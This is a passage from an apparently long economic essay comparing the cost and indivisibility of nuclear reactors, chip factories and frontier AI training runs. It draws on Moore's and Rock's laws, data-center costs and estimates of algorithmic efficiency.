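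Reactors and rockets differ in more than size and number, so comparing them can't establish why their costs diverged. A reactor has to be safe for decades near people's homes, and crews build most of it outdoors at a new site each time, whereas an uncrewed rocket is built in a factory and can fall into the ocean. SpaceX also had strong reasons to cut costs that older contractors lacked, because governments had often paid those contractors' expenses plus a profit. Launch costs stayed flat for thirty years before SpaceX, even though disposable rockets were already small and numerous compared with reactors, which suggests that incentives mattered.

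### Small modular reactors

Small modular reactors could help distinguish between these explanations. They produce up to about 300 megawatts each, and their developers hope to make most of the parts in factories. Amazon and Google are investing in them to supply data centers. If nuclear power grew more expensive because it lacked small, repeated units, these reactors should become cheaper as more are built.

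Small reactors start with a cost disadvantage. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimate that a reactor 10% larger costs about 5% less per kilowatt, after allowing for its longer construction. If this relationship holds for reactors smaller than any in their data, a 300-megawatt reactor costs about 1.9 times as much per kilowatt as a 1,000-megawatt one. Eash-Gates and colleagues collected published forecasts, which use learning rates of 1% to 10% for nuclear plants, with small reactors at the top of that range. At 10%, it would take about 65 reactors of one design to offset the disadvantage, and at 20% about seven. The disadvantage may be smaller, since Liu thinks that large reactors in France and the United States became so complex that their size raised costs.

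Factory work does not guarantee savings either. The builders at Vogtle used prefabricated steel modules filled with concrete, but Eash-Gates and colleagues found that steelwork there was no more productive overall than at earlier plants. Workers still had to weld, wire and inspect the modules on site. Pielke reports that modules also arrived late and incomplete.

Small reactors work, but recent ones have been slow to build. Russia has run two 35-megawatt reactors on a barge since 2020, and China began commercial operation of a 200-megawatt plant with two small gas-cooled reactors in 2023. Each project took more than a decade to build. In the United States, a group of Utah utilities cancelled a NuScale-designed plant in 2023 after its estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion. That was about $20,000 per kilowatt, more than Vogtle cost, and construction had not begun.

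Falling reactor costs are still a forecast. In 2025 Ontario approved four 300-megawatt reactors at Darlington for 20.9 billion Canadian dollars. The budget includes 6.1 billion for the first reactor, 1.6 billion for shared facilities and an average of 4.4 billion for each of the other three. This implies a learning rate of about 20%, twice the highest rate in the forecasts that Eash-Gates and colleagues collected. Ontario does not expect to finish the first reactor until about 2030.

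## How did chips keep improving while their factories grew more expensive?

Chipmaking is one of the most capital-intensive industries, yet chips improved exponentially for half a century. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026. The fourth-quarter forecast in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) would bring the company's revenue for the year to about $176 billion, so it would invest roughly 35 cents for every dollar of sales. *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (Conversable Economist, 2025) puts the usual range at 30 to 50 cents.

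### Moore's law

Moore's law began as an observation about the cheapest way to make an integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one piece of silicon. The technology was only a few years old when Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). He pointed out that adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but also raises the chance that a defect will ruin the whole chip. Cost per component is therefore lowest at an intermediate number, which was about 50 in 1965.

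A simple model shows why that number could grow. Suppose a chip costs the same whatever is on it, and each component works with probability p. A chip with n components then works with probability pⁿ, and the cost per component on working chips is proportional to

1/(n·pⁿ)

The cost per component is lowest when a chip has n = −1/ln p components, where p is the probability that each one works. If 2% of components are defective, that number is about 50, and halving the defect rate raises it to about 100. Moore saw no fundamental obstacle to eliminating defects altogether.

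The number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component had been doubling every year, and Moore extrapolated that it would reach 65,000 in 1975. In 1975, he lowered the expected rate to a doubling every two years. In the speech *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) calculated that a transistor cost about a ten-millionth of what it had in 1960, which works out to a fall of 37% a year.

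### Rock's law

In 1995, Moore also discussed the rising cost of chip factories and their equipment. When he and others founded Intel in 1968, a typical machine cost about $12,000. He now expected a production machine to cost $12 million within a couple of years, although it would process hardly any more wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) per hour. Leading factories then under construction cost more than $2 billion. He had earlier coined the name Rock's law, after the Intel board member Arthur Rock, for the observation that the cost of a factory doubles every four years.

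Taking a factory cost of $2 billion in 1995, Rock's law implies a cost of about $350 million in 1985 and $60 million in 1975. Its projections for the years after 1995 are badly wrong. Intel announced a series of factories at one site in Arizona over the few decades after 1995, and TSMC is now building in the same state.

| Year | Factory | Announced or reported cost | Cost predicted by Rock's law |
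|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Leading factories under construction | over $2 billion | $2 billion (starting point) |
| 2005 | Intel, Arizona | $3 billion | $11 billion |
| 2011 | Intel, Arizona | over $5 billion | $32 billion |
| 2021 | Intel, Arizona | $10 billion each for two | $180 billion |
| 2026 | TSMC, Arizona | up to $25 billion each | $430 billion |

The last figure comes from TSMC's July 2026 announcement of another $100 billion for "four or more" factories, some of which will package chips rather than make them. The factories differ in capacity, so the comparison is rough. But even at $25 billion per factory, costs would have doubled only about every eight and a half years since 1995, and consumer prices roughly doubled over those three decades.

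The prices of chipmaking machines have also been rising more slowly. The most expensive machines are for lithography, which projects a circuit's pattern onto a wafer. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's High-NA chipmaking tool will cost $380 million*, the standard machines that use extreme ultraviolet light cost about $183 million. Their High-NA successors print finer patterns and cost more than twice as much, with DIGITIMES citing a price of up to $400 million. The price of a leading machine therefore doubled about every three years between 1968 and the late 1990s, and has doubled a little less than every six years since.

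Moore thought in 1995 that the industry was close to a financial limit. Capital costs were rising much faster than revenue, and he had come to believe that money would set the pace of technical progress. But progress then sped up: the industry had introduced a new generation of manufacturing technology about every three years, and from the mid-1990s until 2014 it did so every two years (Flamm 2021, *Measuring Moore's Law*). Flamm partly credits the industry's shared technology roadmap, which set dates so that makers of machines, materials and chips knew when each new part of the process had to be ready.

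### What a factory costs per transistor

A $20 billion factory is affordable because it makes so many transistors. Suppose it processes 5,000 wafers a week, the capacity Moore used for his estimates, and has to pay for itself in five years. It would process 1.3 million wafers in that time, so each must cover about $15,400 of the factory's cost. If a wafer yields 40 working AI chips of the largest size, the factory adds $385 to the cost of each chip. Nvidia's H100, a chip of that size, sold for about $26,000 in 2025.

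The same calculation for a $2 billion factory in 1995 shows how costs changed. The table takes its figures for transistors per square centimeter from Intel's Pentium Pro, released in 1995, and the H100, released in 2022. Neither column accounts for defective chips.

| | 1995 factory | 2026 factory |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of factory | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Factory cost per wafer | $1,540 | $15,400 |
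| Wafer diameter | 200 mm | 300 mm |
| Factory cost per square centimeter | $4.90 | $21.80 |
| Transistors per square centimeter | 1.8 million | 9.8 billion |
| Factory cost per million transistors | $2.72 | $0.002 |

The factory became ten times as expensive, but its cost per transistor fell by a factor of about 1,200. Larger wafers helped, since a 300-millimeter wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200-millimeter one, but smaller transistors contributed far more.

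Flamm describes the long-run trend with a similar identity:

cost per transistor = cost of processing an area of silicon × area per transistor

Each new generation of manufacturing technology made the smallest features of a circuit 30% narrower, which halved the area of a transistor. Processing a given area of silicon became more expensive with each generation, but fewer defects and periodic moves to larger wafers kept the cost per area of usable silicon nearly constant. Cost per transistor therefore fell by about 21% a year when transistor area halved every three years, and by about 29% a year when it halved every two years.

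These savings depend on keeping the factory busy. If it sold only a third of its capacity, its cost per AI chip would triple to about $1,150. S&P Global (2026) reports that TSMC used 96.6% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026.

### Many cheap trials

Engineers at a factory that processes thousands of wafers a week have thousands of chances to try a change and see the result. Intel had run about 300,000 trial wafers through its first two High-NA lithography machines by May 2026, according to DIGITIMES. French engineers had far fewer chances with the N4 nuclear reactor, because France built only four of them.

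Chipmakers can also find many of their mistakes before they build a factory. TSMC plans to begin volume production with A14, its next major process, in 2028, and by July 2026 close to 90% of A14's test memory circuits already worked. If they had failed, the company would have lost some wafers and time rather than a factory full of unsuitable equipment.

However, someone could fairly count each new manufacturing process, rather than each wafer, as an attempt. Each process takes TSMC years and requires new factories and machines. By that definition chips have large units too, and the hypothesis wrongly predicts that they would have stalled decades ago. Whitney's comparison of chips with aircraft is a convincing defense, since engineers can learn much more from testing part of a chip than from testing part of an aircraft.

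Even when each trial is cheap, many trials can cost a lot in total. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) divided the growth rate of chip density by the number of researchers working on it, which they estimated from research spending and wages. Doubling density at the same pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research effort grew by about 7% a year while density kept growing at the same rate, so each researcher's contribution to that rate halved roughly every ten years.

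Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a response to an earlier version of the study, objected that the need for 18 times as many researchers is hardly surprising, because chips had by then gone through about 25 doublings and the latest one added tens of millions of times as many transistors to a given area as the first. Whether ideas have become "harder to find" does depend on whether one measures percentage growth or the number of transistors added, but the industry had to pay for the extra researchers either way.

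### Paying for the next factory

Sales grew fast enough to cover much of the rising cost. Moore credited the industry's progress to a "fantastically elastic market" and to the fact that shrinking a transistor improved nearly everything about it at once. In an elastic market, lower prices increase the quantity sold enough to raise total revenue. If the price of a transistor halves and buyers want three times as many, revenue rises by 50%. Cheaper chips created new uses, from pocket calculators to phones, whereas few passengers would pay for a faster airplane.

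Even this market had limits. Moore estimated that semiconductors made up about 0.1% of the world economy in 1986, and that the trend would take them to 1% by 2005 and 10% by 2025. He thought a share much above 1% was unlikely, and in 2025 it was still below 1%. Factory costs could not have kept doubling every four years unless sales had grown much faster or fewer companies had built factories.

More than twenty companies made the most advanced logic chips, the kind that process data rather than store it, in the early 2000s. Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung* counts three today and attributes this to the capital, expertise and experience required. If total sales stay the same, going from twenty companies to three gives each remaining company almost seven times as much revenue on average. That would pay for about eleven years of rising factory costs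 under Rock's law. Going from three to one would pay for another six years, after which no further consolidation would be possible.

Companies that left could still sell advanced chips by paying TSMC to make them. AMD, for example, already bought many of its best processors from TSMC when its other supplier, GlobalFoundries, stopped developing leading-edge technology in 2018. In Communications of the ACM, Willy Shih of Harvard Business School asked whether less competition would mean less effort to advance the technology. Paolo Gargini, who had led work on the industry's roadmap, replied that two suppliers were enough and three were great. Intel's later troubles support the case for having at least two. When Intel was slow to adopt extreme ultraviolet machines and lost its lead to TSMC, its customers could buy chips elsewhere.

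TSMC can now pay for its factories out of its own income. In the second quarter of 2026 its operations generated about 1.6 times as much cash as it spent on plant and equipment. In October it raised its forecast of sales growth for the year to 44% but left its capital budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). An analyst quoted in LaPedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (2026) expects capital spending of $80 billion in 2027 and $100 billion in 2028. Much of this growth depends on demand for AI chips, so a slump in AI would leave TSMC with expensive, underused factories.

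Cost also affects which improvements chipmakers choose. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel has begun using High-NA machines in volume production. TSMC has so far decided that its latest processes don't need them. High prices have therefore delayed adoption of a working machine, which is a mild form of what the capital hypothesis predicts.

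### Where chips did stall

The heat that stopped clock speeds from climbing comes from transistors as they switch. The power each one uses is roughly proportional to

C·V²·f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Making every dimension 30% smaller reduces C by 30%. For decades engineers could also reduce V by 30% and raise f by 43%. Each transistor then used about half as much power, and since twice as many fit in the same area, the chip ran faster without getting hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

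Rapid increases in chip speed ended in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer reduce the voltage much without letting too much current leak through transistors that were switched off. At a constant voltage, making transistors 30% smaller in every dimension raises the heat from each square centimeter of the chip by 43%. If the chip also runs 43% faster, the heat doubles instead. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 megahertz in 1971, and its fastest ran at 3,800 megahertz in 2004, an increase of about 30% a year. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop chip reached 6,200 megahertz in short bursts, an increase of 2.5% a year.

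Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip instead. This helps with work that a program can divide into parts, such as graphics and later AI, but does little for a program that has to perform its steps in order.

Economists disagree about how fast the price of computing fell. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) adjusted the prices of Intel processors for measured performance and found that they fell 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, while the official US index fell only 6% a year. After four years, a given level of performance would cost 11% of its original price by the first measure and 78% by the second. Indexes based on technical features such as clock speed also showed price declines slowing sharply, but Byrne and colleagues argued that those features no longer reflected the performance users were getting.

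Flamm concluded instead that price declines had slowed. He argues that Intel processor prices probably appear to fall as fast as before because the statistical model omits relevant chip characteristics. He also found slower price declines for memory chips and for chips made by contract manufacturers, and those findings don't depend on how Intel's processors are measured. This makes a general slowdown more likely than not, although its size is uncertain.

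Physical improvements have also slowed. The industry expected to move to 450-millimeter wafers in about 2012 but never did, so it has had no large saving from wafer size since about 2002. TSMC's A14 process will fit close to 20% more transistors into a given area than the process it began using in volume in late 2025. Spread over two to three years, that is an increase of 6% to 10% a year, compared with 41% when density doubled every two years. If A14 raises the cost of processing a wafer by more than 20%, each transistor will become more expensive. Process names such as "2-nanometer" don't show this slowdown because they are mainly for marketing, as Wong and Plummer (2023) explain.

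### AI chips

Computing on AI chips is still getting cheaper quickly. In *Chip performance per dollar*, Epoch AI estimates that the number of computing operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's central estimate was still 49% in November 2026.

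The estimate divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them, so popular chips count for more. It covers 24 chips and only twelve quarters, from 2023 through 2025. Price-performance rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A trend fitted to one such jump could easily be too steep.

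Performance per dollar also rose 49% a year over the longer period from 2016 to 2025, which is somewhat reassuring. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, or 37 times as much per dollar. However, these are only two chips from one company, and the P100 had no circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI. Nvidia added those circuits in 2017 and can't repeat that one-time gain.

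The figures also describe theoretical peak performance, adjusted for the number of bits in each operation. Real programs often get less, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The prices are uncertain too. Epoch AI uses market prices for Nvidia's chips but something closer to production cost for Google's and Amazon's, which makes Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer.

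Price-performance can keep rising for some time even if transistors stop getting cheaper, because the factory's share of an AI chip's price is small ($385 of $26,000 in the example above). Better designs could give buyers more computing from the same silicon, and competition could reduce Nvidia's profit margin. But the margin can fall only so far, and designers will find it harder to keep up a 49% yearly gain if each new process gives them only a few more transistors.

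## How large and indivisible is frontier AI training?

A final training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, its hardware costs billions, and a site large enough to house that hardware can cost tens of billions. The capital hypothesis is about the cost of one attempt at improvement, so the relevant figure is how much of this a developer has to pay for each attempt.

### What a final run costs

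*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the training costs of 45 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. The estimates included electricity and the hardware's depreciation during training, but not the hardware's full purchase price. By this measure, the cost of a frontier training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The most expensive run of 2017, for the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, cost $600,000, while the run for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, cost $40 million.

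Any of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of three or four. The growth rate is more reliable, because a second method, based on cloud rental prices, gave costs about twice as high but nearly the same growth rate, 2.6-fold a year.

On average, AI chips made up 44% of the cost of a training run, other server parts 29%, the network linking the servers 17% and electricity 9%. These figures leave out staff. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of four models, including experiments, and found that researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of it.

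Growth seems to have slowed since then. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's estimates to track the cost of the most expensive training run to date. By July 2026 the record was about $400 million, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. That is a doubling every year. At the earlier rate, the record would have reached about $740 million. But the data cover only some models, so a more expensive run could be missing.

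### Most research compute goes elsewhere

Before a final run, developers try ideas at smaller scales, generate training data and train models they never release. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, but only about $500 million of it on the final runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) checks whether OpenAI was unusual, using the research compute spending that two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they listed their shares in January 2026.

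The companies did not disclose what their final runs cost, so Denain and Wu estimated it from the number of computing operations each model needed:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it can perform per second, and utilization is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. For most models, the cost estimates assume Nvidia H800 chips, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, rented at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 30% utilization, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 94 million chip-hours and cost $140 million to $280 million.

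| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $500 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

Final training runs accounted for less than half of the spending at all three companies, although OpenAI's budget was more than twenty times as large as either of the others. The exact shares are uncertain. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its Hailuo video models are excluded, and one of those models could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Z.ai's estimated share is probably too high, because the company's disclosure leaves out research done on hardware it owns. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final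 runs, so final runs make up a larger share of the computing than of the spending.

Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as its final run. OpenAI's 2024 spending implies a factor of about ten. OpenAI's budget also covered basic research and unreleased models, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who budgets only for the final run will badly underestimate the cost of reaching the frontier. If OpenAI's ratio still holds, a $400 million run comes with about $4 billion of research compute.

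Under the capital hypothesis, though, the low share favors AI, because developers can spread most of their research budget over many small trials. If OpenAI had spent half of the other $4.5 billion on experiments costing $1 million each, it could have run 2,250 of them in a year. Chipmakers learn from trial wafers in much the same way, but EDF could not build a $1 million version of a reactor to test whether the full-size one would work.

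### Chips, racks, buildings and sites

AI hardware comes in small pieces, with chips grouped into servers, servers into racks, and racks into buildings, of which a site may have several. One current Nvidia system puts 72 chips in a rack. Epoch AI has estimated that a site with a gigawatt of server power typically costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. If each chip and its share of the server need about 1.4 kilowatts, as at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, the hardware costs about $40,000 per chip, or $3 million for a rack of 72. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a more recent estimate of $38 billion for the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data center.

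The largest AI data center by power capacity is the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the site's computing hardware could draw 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. SpaceX's Colossus 2 was second at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was third at 824. About four in five of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts at a site in Wisconsin in 2028.

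Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity doubled every seven months over a similar period. Power therefore grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing capacity 3.3-fold, so the record sites gained about 40% more computing per watt each year. This gain in efficiency also explains how Colossus 2 can have the most computing capacity while New Carlisle has the most power. Growth used to be slower, with the performance of leading systems doubling every nine months (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025) and their power every 13 months (Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*).

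Owners can start using a data center site before it is finished. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's New Carlisle site had computing power equivalent to 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips in June 2025, 470,000 that December and 690,000 the following March. Anthropic can train models in the first buildings while Amazon puts up the next ones, and Amazon can stop adding buildings if demand falls. By contrast, a nuclear reactor produces no power until the whole plant works, and an airliner can't carry passengers until its development is finished.

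### What a run needs all at once

The run of 10²⁶ operations takes 94 million chip-hours however many chips share the work, as long as they stay equally busy. One chip would need 10,700 years, a thousand chips nearly 11 years and 100,000 chips 39 days. A developer that can afford only a thousand chips would finish long after competitors had moved on to newer models. Frontier developers have to use so many chips at once more because of competition than because of the total cost.

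Those chips also have to exchange results before each adjustment to the parameters, because each one processes only part of the data or holds only part of the model. If a step takes ten seconds of computing and two seconds of communication, doubling the number of chips may cut the computing to five seconds, but it doesn't shorten the communication. The step then takes seven seconds, which is more than half of the original twelve. A training run therefore needs a well-connected cluster rather than spare chips scattered across many ordinary data centers, and the network accounts for a sixth of the run's cost.

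Even a very large run doesn't necessarily need a whole site. Buying the hardware that trained GPT-4 would have cost $800 million, twenty times the cost of the run. If that ratio still holds, the $400 million record run needed about $8 billion of hardware, roughly a quarter of what goes into a one-gigawatt site. Epoch AI cautions that one site can run many jobs or serve several users. The buildings at a site may not share a network.

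Electricity supply is harder to divide than chips. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that training Google's Gemini Ultra needed 35 megawatts. Extending the trend, they projected that AI supercomputers would need a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear plant (Quartz, 2026), by 2029. New Carlisle reached a gigawatt about three years early, although that figure is for the whole site rather than a single training system. Amazon can add chips one rack at a time, but it can't use them until the site has a grid connection, and a utility has to build a whole transmission line at once.

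Developers have partly worked around limits on power supply. SpaceX's AI division installed mobile generators at Colossus 1 because the local grid was too weak. Companies also build where power is easier to get, such as Texas, which has plentiful natural gas and fewer regulatory obstacles, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. They could also split a single run across several sites, which would reduce the power needed at each one but slow communication between chips.

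### Reusing hardware before it ages

The GPT-4 training run used up about 5% of the hardware's purchase cost, and the hardware could then be used for other work. Developers can use the same cluster to run experiments, do a final training run, and then answer customers' requests. They can also use it to train a completely different kind of model, because a model's design is in the software. When a training run fails, the developer loses the chip-hours and the staff time but keeps the chips.

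The hardware can even go to a competitor. Elon Musk's AI company opened Colossus 1 in 2024 to train its own models, and Anthropic now uses it. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), citing SpaceX's share-sale filing, reports that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use more than 220,000 chips. Either company can cancel with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to about $3.75 billion at any time. That is a large sum, but no airline or utility could rent an aircraft program or a half-built reactor for three months. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google, according to Epoch AI.

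Chips lose value quickly because newer ones do more computing for the same money. Cottier and colleagues assumed a loss of 28% a year, which leaves 38% of the purchase price after three years and 20% after five. If price-performance keeps rising by 49% a year, as it has recently, a chip would be worth 30% of its price after three years and 14% after five. The Colossus 1 deal suggests that chips can stay useful longer than these rates imply when computing is scarce, since its oldest chips will be nearly five years old when the contract ends.

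The useful life of the chips has a large effect on what a site costs to own. Epoch AI converts the purchase price of equipment into a yearly cost by multiplying it by

r/(1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

where r is the annual return that investors require and n is the equipment's life in years. Epoch AI's factor is 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings. At a return of 6.5%, those factors correspond to lives of about five and eleven years. A one-gigawatt site then costs $8.5 billion a year. If the computing hardware lasts only three years, the cost rises to about $13 billion, and if it lasts seven, it falls to $7 billion.

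Electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion of the $8.5 billion, based on Epoch AI's assumptions about price and use. Switching off idle chips therefore saves very little, so the owner has almost as much reason to keep them busy as a chipmaker has to keep its factory full. Renters avoid some of the risk of owning idle chips, but Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic, which has relied heavily on other companies' data centers, plans to set up its own.

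Fast aging also helps owners of AI hardware, because it makes them much less likely than a reactor's owner to be stuck with an old design. If the hardware lasts five years, they replace a fifth of it each year even if they aren't expanding.

### Beside a reactor, an airliner and a chip process

The table counts only full-scale attempts, such as a final training run or a complete reactor. The dollar figures come from different years, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

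| | Frontier model | Reactor | Airliner | Leading chip process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | Poleg: hundreds of millions of dollars for the final run. Estimate: $8 billion to buy the hardware | Kleidon and Lesch: €23 billion at Flamanville, with interest. Estimate from Ontario's budget: C$5 billion for a small reactor | *A cycle of misery*: $12 billion to $14 billion for the 777, and up to $30 billion for a new model with overruns | TSMC: up to $25 billion for one factory. Estimate: several billion more for research |
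| Time per attempt | Epoch AI: about three months. Epoch AI: under two years if it needs a new site | Grubler: 5 to 10.5 years to build in France | Estimate: 5 to 10 years | TSMC: 5 to 7 years |
| Attempts per year, worldwide | Estimate: 10 to 20 | Estimate: 5 to 10, mostly of existing designs | Estimate: one every five years or so | Estimate: about one |
| Reuse of the equipment | Epoch AI: experiments, training and serving customers | Estimate: decades of electricity, but no trials of other designs | Estimate: buildings and some tools | TSMC: some machines move to the next process |
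| Firms able to try | Epoch AI: the five best-resourced developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta | Estimate: about ten, many with state backing | Estimate: two or three | Tom's Hardware: three |

Frontier training differs most from the other three in how long it takes. A developer that uses one cluster for three-month runs could complete four in a year, each drawing on the results of the last. In practice, developers make fewer full-scale runs because they need time for experiments and testing.

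Less encouragingly, frontier AI has only a few more serious competitors than leading-edge chipmaking does. All of them depend heavily on TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But the number of competitors could grow beyond five. Epoch AI estimates that these five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so other companies could in principle rent enough for a large run. They would also need the researchers and the much larger budget for experiments.

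A training run most resembles a new chip design that a customer sends to TSMC, since each uses only a share of an expensive plant. The comparison makes AI training look a little smaller and more divisible than it is, because a new chip design may need only a few wafers, while a frontier run occupies a large, closely linked part of a data center for months. A frontier run is still much closer to a chip design than to a reactor, but the sites and power supplies it depends on are large and indivisible.

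Frontier training runs are small relative to what their funders can pay. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a $400 million run would take less than 1% of it. Boeing, by contrast, spent more than the whole company was worth on the 707. Compute budgets have also grown faster than the cost of the largest known run. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose ninetyfold, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while the cost of the largest known run rose tenfold. But much of that money goes to serving customers, and Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure spending already equaled 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

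A single training run could take up a much larger share of a developer's budget if developers started using whole sites for one run. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips in July 2026. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, using the whole site for three months would cost between $3.6 billion and $7.1 billion, or 7% to 14% of OpenAI's compute budget for the year. A company with that budget could afford one failed run but not many.

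## How much of AI progress is bought with computing power?

A developer can improve a frontier model by training it with more compute, or by finding methods and data that get more out of the same compute. Only adding compute makes each training run more expensive, so high costs threaten progress much more if it comes mainly from bigger runs. By the most direct estimate, extra training compute accounts for a little under half of recent progress at the frontier. The estimate is very uncertain and leaves out the compute that developers use to find better methods.

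### Effective compute

Effective compute is the physical compute used to train a model, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is how many times less compute a developer needs than it would have needed with an older set of methods and data.

Suppose a developer trains one model with 10²⁵ operations and its successor, a year later, with 3 × 10²⁵. If the developer's methods have become six times as efficient, the second model has an effective compute of 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, the number the old methods would need to match it. Effective compute has grown eighteenfold. Because the two factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is calculated using logarithms. Physical compute contributed log 3/log 18, or 38%, and efficiency the other 62%.

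The measure works badly for a model trained on a larger model's output. Epoch AI points out that researchers usually count only the smaller model's compute, so the compute savings look bigger than they are.

### How fast efficiency is improving

Nobody can observe efficiency directly, and a benchmark hard enough for today's models is useless for those of a few years ago. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore began by placing 179 models on a single scale, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is

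S(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and S is a sigmoid running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k·log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with a given increase in compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The paper estimates k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same family differ in compute but share the same methods and data. It then uses the average k, 0.168, to calculate b for the other models. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

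Frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year. Better methods and data account for about 54% of the rise, and training compute accounts for the rest. The compute share implies that compute per training run grew about 4.5-fold a year, which is close to Sevilla and Roldán's separate estimate of 4.1-fold.

Everything depends on k, however, and the three families disagree about it.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% interval |
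|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

If more compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range runs from 1 (no gain at all) to 50. With training compute held constant, capability would have risen by 0.1 to 0.5 a year, or between a fifth and nine tenths of the actual pace.

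In a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho raised the central estimate to tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold, after allowing for improvements in the later stages of training. Ho described this as a best guess and called the evidence shoddy.

### The case that methods matter more

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models take less compute to train than outsiders had assumed. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that recent growth in capabilities had come mainly from algorithmic progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reported that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, said that some had used far less, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*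 (2026). The 10²⁶ figure covers every stage of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there pointed out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

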